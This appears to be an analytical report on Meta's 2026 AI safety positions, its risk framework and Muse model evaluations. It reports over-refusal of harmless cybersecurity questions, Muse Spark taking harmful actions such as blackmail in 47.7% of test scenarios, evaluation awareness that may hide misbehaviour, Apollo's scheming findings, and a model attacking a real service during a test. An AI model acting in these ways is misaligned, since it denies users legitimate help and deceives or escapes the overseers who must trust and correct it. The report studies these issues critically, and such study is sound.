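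Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest case for the theory, which is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve themselves. He argues that any lab that refuses to devote substantial computing power to this will fall behind. But a system that learned to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt could outweigh everyone else combined, and would become the single superintelligence he fears. He hopes that several labs will reach this point at around the same time. He also wants them to commit the "significant majority" of computing power to people's own goals, and to coordinate if a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour.

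Directing a majority of the world's computing power might achieve little, even at his own figure of 80%. Suppose self-improving systems use the other 20%. If they become 100 times as efficient and nothing else does, their 20% is worth 2,000 units against the people's 80, and people direct less than 4% of the total. The commitment therefore protects people only if the improvements quickly reach the models that serve them. Zuckerberg may expect this, since he writes that labs absorb one another's innovations within months, but a self-improving system might make such gains faster than that.

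He adds that such a system would by definition be advancing its own goals, and that this is "not inherently harmful by itself" as long as the balance of power favours people, which it no longer does in the example above.

### Two uses of "alignment"

Zhao's aim of aligning ASI "to empower people" fits well with Zuckerberg's view of alignment, even though Zuckerberg's essay a year later called the conventional view "fundamentally flawed". Zuckerberg is rejecting the idea of a single system that is good for everyone. He still uses "alignment" for agents that share the goals and values of the person they work for, within legal and safety limits, and he says Meta will focus heavily on alignment in this sense.

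Zhao's post and the essay would conflict if he had in mind one superintelligence with one set of values. His use of "it" doesn't establish this, because people often refer to AI in the singular. There is no good reason to infer a disagreement from his post, which is also too short to show that he agrees with the essay's theory of safety.

Much of the technical problem is the same whether the intended aims come from a company or from a user, because developers have to make a model pursue those aims even when nobody is checking. Personal alignment adds the problem of serving many different aims. Reward models, which Zhao led work on for GPT-4, typically learn from many people's judgements, so they suit a common standard better than billions of individual ones. Zuckerberg does not explain how Meta would train a model to serve each user's values.

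He is also vague about the limits. He gives an easy example of what he dislikes, a leading model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Meta will also have to decide which requests are too dangerous, and whenever it does, it imposes some values of its own, so it differs from other labs only in degree.

### Wang's warning

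On 22 November 2026, Wang wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had just announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Wang thought models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research. The remaining obstacles were specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*.

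Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as humans in every field. He also criticised people in the industry for the "lazy thinking" of treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to build it safely, and he opposed any "handover" of society to AI.

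The post alarmed people on both the left and the right. Wang replied that this path was not inevitable and that he was proud of Meta's safety work. He cited the company's decision to delay Muse for months and Zuckerberg's call for labs to spend most of their computing power on serving people.

Much of this agrees with the August essay. Zuckerberg had also warned about self-improvement, and Wang's hope that all humans will have "greater agency and empowerment" fits the essay closely. Wang and Zuckerberg differ more on what makes superintelligence dangerous. Zuckerberg worries mainly that too few people will control it. Wang's example of a system 1,000 times as capable is about the gap between AI and people, which giving everyone a copy does not narrow. Zuckerberg had also complained that AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom", and three months later Wang, his AI chief, was talking about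 the dangers too.

### Open weights

If wide distribution keeps people safe, one would expect Meta to favour open weights, which means releasing a model's parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. Zuckerberg calls this "open source". Meta released the weights of its Llama models, including Llama 4. Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter was more cautious about open releases, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took it as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale them back. Meta later did not release the weights of Muse Spark.

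In the August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg said Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". The same day, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer. It also said it would give developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, Chan and Ortutay report.

This kind of access spreads the benefits of a model, but Meta still controls the terms. One argument for keeping that control is safety, since a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and users can train away the safeguards. Zuckerberg argues for openness by comparing models to open-source software, where many people find flaws and everyone can upgrade to the repaired version. But an attacker who has downloaded a dangerous model has no reason to upgrade. Zuckerberg gives no rule in the essay for deciding which models Meta will open.

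He also wants the United States to loosen its restrictions on training data and to protect distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. He argues that American open models will otherwise lose to foreign ones. Platformer notes that these proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests, including its defence against lawsuits over training data.

### Slowing down

In July 2026, over 1,100 people working at the major AI companies signed a joint statement asking the US government to draw up a plan for slowing AI development. Platformer notes that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among them. It is unclear whether Zhao signed.

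In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Zuckerberg disagreed, writing on X that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and faced "significant liability" if it did not. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months for safety and security and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

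The delay counts in his favour. But a month earlier he had written that even a two-month lead in AI was "incredibly valuable", and a lead that valuable gives each lab a strong incentive to hurry. Liability also does little to deter companies from risking a catastrophe so large that none of them could pay for it.

Coordination may also face legal objections. Days after Zuckerberg's post, four consumers sued four of Meta's rivals, but not Meta, alleging that the push for a slowdown was an agreement to hold back product improvements. Constantin (2026) writes in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that the plaintiffs' case closely matches Zuckerberg's reasons for staying out.

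Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown again in October, when Meta released Muse Wonder. Forlini describes coordination as a weakest-link problem, since a single holdout could force everyone else to speed up again. How much one holdout matters depends on how close it is to the leaders. Meta was close in October, but by late November its rivals were far enough ahead that they could have slowed for a while without Meta passing them.

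On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

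Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules so that cautious labs are not left behind, which directly conflicts with Zuckerberg's position. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". No public reply from Meta has surfaced, though the proposal was only days old in early December. Zuckerberg's objections to coordination seem to apply to it. Wang may find it harder to dismiss, because he had just written that he could hardly imagine people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as they are.

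## How Meta tests its models for danger

Zuckerberg argues that every lab already has good reason to move at a safe pace, which makes the rules Meta sets for itself important. Those rules are in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark came out. They cover catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and cannot feasibly regain that ability.

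Meta counts a harm only if it meets four conditions. Meta must be able to identify a plausible path to the harm and simulate that path. The harm must be catastrophic, it must be something nobody could currently cause in the same way without general-purpose AI, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition excludes damage that builds up slowly or that people can partly repair, which Meta leaves to its other safety processes. Nuclear weapons and AI-controlled machines such as drone swarms are on a separate list of risks that Meta is still studying.

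### From a threat scenario to a test

Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, such as AI making it much cheaper to carry out a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or large financial losses. Meta and its advisers then write a threat scenario that could lead to that outcome, such as a model helping someone break into a company with ordinary defences and steal its most valuable secrets. They list the abilities a model would need for this and choose tests for those abilities.

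The easier cyber tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a vulnerable system. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each puzzle. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates its risk "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk "high" and can't deploy it until it has been tested on realistic attacks. The high rating could stand if, for example, the model broke into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alert. The 75% threshold is deliberately low. If all puzzles were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded on only 13% of single attempts would reach it, because $1-0.87^{10}\approx 0.75$.

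To assess the risk of loss of control, Meta tests whether a model could undermine its developers' ability to evaluate it before release or monitor it afterwards. The early tests include software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, and exercises in which the model must pursue a second, competing task without doing worse at its main one. If a model passes, Meta gives it harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer at the company.

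Meta also measures propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. It gives two example limits for models that have reached certain abilities. A model should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and take harmful actions in at most 50% of the scenarios in Agentic Misalignment, where a simulated company threatens to replace the model or gives it conflicting goals. These limits are lenient, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no harmful actions when Meta ran Agentic Misalignment on them.

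### What blocks a release, and who decides

Meta rates a model's risk as high if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. The risk is critical if continuing to develop the model could do so, or if a release would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned setting. Meta can still release a high-risk model, but only if it shows that safeguards reduce the remaining risk to moderate or lower. On BioTIER, a set of requests related to biological weapons, Meta's example standard requires at least 80% of responses to be refusals or otherwise safe, and at least 40% under a typical range of attacks.

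The original *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which Meta linked to safety commitments it had signed in May 2024, had harsher labels: "Do not release" for high risk and "Stop" for critical. The new version permits both release and development with sufficient safeguards. However, it adds loss of control to the risks covered and broadens the test from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. Meta calls the update "more rigorous", which is a fair description of which models get flagged but less so of what happens to them afterwards.

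Wang, the chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk assign the rating, and deployment requires Wang's approval. Wang is also responsible for catching up with Meta's rivals. Meta is developing a whistleblowing procedure that would send employees' reports to the same two executives and to internal governance staff. Outside experts advise where Meta considers it appropriate, but the framework does not give them a veto.

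No public document shows that Zhao takes part in this process. The 2025 framework predates his arrival at Meta, the 2026 version gives the chief scientist no role, and Meta's account of the Muse Spark decision lists only the same two posts as key decision-makers. He may well take part, though, since research teams review the risk that remains after safeguards.

### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

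Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the model's launch. Meta tested the model without the product's filters to measure what it could do without safeguards. For some tests, Meta used a "helpful-only" version that had never had alignment training.

Meta rated Muse Spark without safeguards as high-risk for chemical and biological weapons. The model did substantially better than human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On Meta's tests of the practical obstacles to an attack, it scored 67% for chemical threats, 50% for biological threats and 92% for carrying out an operation. One of the unnamed open-weight models Meta tested for comparison scored 53%, 56% and 92% on the same tests. Under the old "uniquely enable" wording, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little to what was already available, so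 the high rating is a point in favour of the new standard.

Meta then added refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' long-term behaviour. With these in place, Meta AI, the assistant that runs on Muse Spark, responded safely to 98.0% of BioTIER requests and 99.4% of requests about chemical agents, compared with 75.4% and 88.4% for GPT-5.4. Meta's lead may be smaller than it looks, because it tested its own finished product but reached rival models through developer interfaces, without whatever extra protection the rivals build into their apps.

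The safeguards also increased refusals of harmless cybersecurity questions. The bare model refused 11% of them, while Meta AI refused 30% in its default mode and 18% in its thinking mode. Resisting a determined attacker is harder than refusing direct requests. In a broader test of Meta's content rules, automated attackers that adapted over several turns succeeded against the bare model 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6.

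Meta rated cyber risk moderate or lower even without safeguards. On its first attempt, Muse Spark solved 65% of the puzzles in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. It completed none of the ten scenarios in the more demanding CyScenarioBench.

The loss-of-control rating was also moderate or lower, partly because Muse Spark struggled to pursue a hidden objective without doing its main task noticeably worse. In the Agentic Misalignment test, however, the model took a harmful action, such as blackmail or corporate espionage, in 47.7% of 234 scenarios. That is just under Meta's 50% limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 52.5%, so the true rate could be above the limit. Meta published the limit a day before launching the model, and outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the limit before or after seeing the result.

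Meta had two reasons for not giving this result more weight. The scenarios are unrealistic because they leave the model no ethical way to preserve its goal, and Muse Spark was not yet working as an autonomous agent in Meta's products. The second reason no longer applied once Meta launched a personal agent in September.

### Evaluation awareness

Before the release, Meta asked Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, to run its own alignment tests on Muse Spark. Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. Muse Spark often identified scenarios as "alignment tests", named Apollo in its reasoning, and reasoned that it should behave well because this was a safety evaluation. Apollo also found that scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers do not want, was limited in realistic settings but much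 more common when the model had a strong incentive and favourable conditions.

A behavioural test is useful only if the model would do the same thing outside the test. Suppose that a model acts harmfully in 1% of cases when it recognises a test and in 10% when it does not. If it recognises 80% of the test scenarios, the testers see harm in

$$0.8\times 1\%+0.2\times 10\%=2.8\%$$

of runs, while users would see it in 10%. More testing of the same kind would measure the 2.8% more precisely but would never reveal the 10%.

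Apollo's finding doesn't establish that Muse Spark has such a gap. A model can recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway, or mistake real requests for tests and be just as careful with them. Checking for a gap requires comparing the model's behaviour with and without awareness of being tested, which Meta tried to do.

Meta had a language model read Muse Spark's reasoning on its alignment tests and flag any suspicion of being tested. Averaged across the tests, suspicion appeared in 10.9% of samples and explicit recognition of being tested in 3.9%. The suspicion rate was 17.6% on public benchmarks but 1.0% on Meta's unpublished ones (Meta's report gives 19.8% and 2.0% elsewhere). Muse Spark's training data may have included material about the public benchmarks, or the unpublished ones may be more realistic.

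The model's behaviour differed significantly on three of the ten tests in this comparison, and on all three it did better when it was suspicious. Meta's summary gives the figure as three of twenty, apparently because it also counts tests where the model showed no awareness. On AbstentionBench, which contains questions that a model should decline to answer, the model declined correctly in over 80% of suspicious runs and under 60% of the others. When Meta asked about missing images, the model invented an answer 14% of the time if suspicious and 32% if not. On a test of following the right instructions when they conflict, the difference was about four points.

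These differences would barely change the overall scores. Only 8.5% of AbstentionBench runs contained suspicion, so even if suspicion caused the entire gap, removing it would lower the model's score by two or three percentage points. But this counts only suspicion that the model put into words. Any runs with unstated suspicion are in the comparison group, where they would hide part of the effect.

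The tests that showed no difference are not very reassuring either. On the sycophancy test, which measures whether a model flatters its users, only 3 of 1,319 samples contained suspicion, far too few to detect a difference. On DeceptionBench, 36% did, but the model deceived so rarely, with or without suspicion, that there was little room for a difference. Meta also notes that the comparison does not establish cause and effect. For example, an obviously artificial scenario could prompt both suspicion and good behaviour.

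Meta released the model because it found almost no awareness of being tested, and no good evidence of deliberate underperformance, on the tests of dangerous capabilities, which largely determine the risk rating. This argument is strongest for chemical and biological weapons, where Meta had already assigned a high rating, so hidden ability would have mattered less. It is weaker for cybersecurity and loss of control, where the lower ratings depended on the model performing to its full ability. Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

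### Later Muse models

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the same risk ratings to the version that runs several agents in parallel. The ratings changed in July with Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta also offered to outside developers. Meta could no longer rule out high cyber risk before safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), but it again rated the risk remaining after safeguards as moderate or lower in all three areas.

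| Test | What the score measures | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Safe responses to biological-weapons requests | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles solved on the first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment | Scenarios with a harmful action | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks through text the agent reads | 11.9% | 0.7% |
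| GDM Situational Awareness | Knowledge of its own circumstances | 29.3% | 55.1% |

The most striking change is the fall in harmful actions from 47.7% to 1.1%. In April, Meta said it was working to reduce this behaviour before the model was used as an agent, and the training may well have succeeded. However, Agentic Misalignment is a public benchmark, the kind that the earlier model was most likely to recognise as a test, and the situational awareness score nearly doubled over the same period. Better recognition of the test could also explain the fall. Results on private scenarios that the model had never encountered would be better evidence.

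Meta launched Muse Wonder in October with a model card and promised a full safety report "soon". In the card, Meta reached much the same conclusion about biological and chemical misuse, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*. It could not rule out high risk without safeguards, and it rated the remaining risk with them as moderate or lower. Meta also called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date", but outsiders could not properly assess that claim without the full report.

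Meta's framework requires a separate report only for "frontier" models, which either took at least $10^{26}$ operations to train or are likely to match or exceed earlier models in the dangerous areas. That could exclude smaller models such as Muse Ember, which Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presented in November as suited to the work that agents "repeat all day".

Meta uses some tests that outsiders designed. One is PropensityBench, which researchers at the University of Maryland developed with Scale AI, Wang's former company, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. But Meta's own scientists ran the tests, so they were not an outside audit.

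In July 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland, graded Meta's public summary of Muse Spark's training data. In the part of the evaluation about the document itself, Meta scored 72 out of 100 for transparency and 48 for usefulness. A good summary can help people see where a model's data came from, but these scores do not measure whether the model is dangerous or whether its safeguards work.

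### The August security incident

In August 2026, one of Meta's models reportedly exploited a vulnerability in another company's real service during a cybersecurity evaluation that Meta conducted with the testing company Irregular. An error in setting up the test environment had given the model access to the internet, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. According to ThreatCluster, an automated digest of security news, the model was Muse Spark 1.1, and Meta disclosed the incident and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

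The model's task was to attack computers, so it may have been following its instructions when it attacked a target that nobody had intended. That would be a failure of containment rather than disobedience. Still, a more cautious model might have detected that the target was real and stopped.

Muse Spark 1.1 had succeeded in only 0.8% of first attempts on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, so a model with a low average score can still be harmful when it reaches a real network. Meta's framework lists loss of containment among the risks that still need better tests, so it does not yet set a threshold for it. The framework does commit Meta to updating a model's safety report after a major incident.

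### Complaints about the Muse agent

Meta launched its personal agent, also called Muse, in September. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, which holds both the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). Sheasha, a vice president at MSL, explained how the agent works in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) so that users could judge how far to trust it.

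Two weeks later, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a flaw that had no fix. Meta knew about it but had not commented or issued a patch by 22 September.

Other complaints are about what the agent does with access the user has chosen to give it, which a sealed-off machine does little to prevent. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users — but not in a good way* warns that agents can behave unexpectedly when given permission to use large amounts of personal data. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, discusses people who never signed up. Meta's 3.9 billion users could add details about their friends, relatives and contacts to the agent's memory, and a user's consent does not cover those people.

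Meta had found a related weakness in its own tests in April. On CIMemories, which checks whether a model reveals personal details only where appropriate, Muse Spark disclosed 78% of the details in at least one inappropriate context over repeated attempts, compared with 5% for GPT-5.4. The agent came five months and several updates later, so its rate may be much lower. Pogorelec reports that Meta trained Muse Wonder not to share private information without permission. Meta also recommends that a person confirm any action the agent cannot undo. But the scaling framework does not cover privacy failures of this kind, so even a serious one would not raise a model's risk rating.
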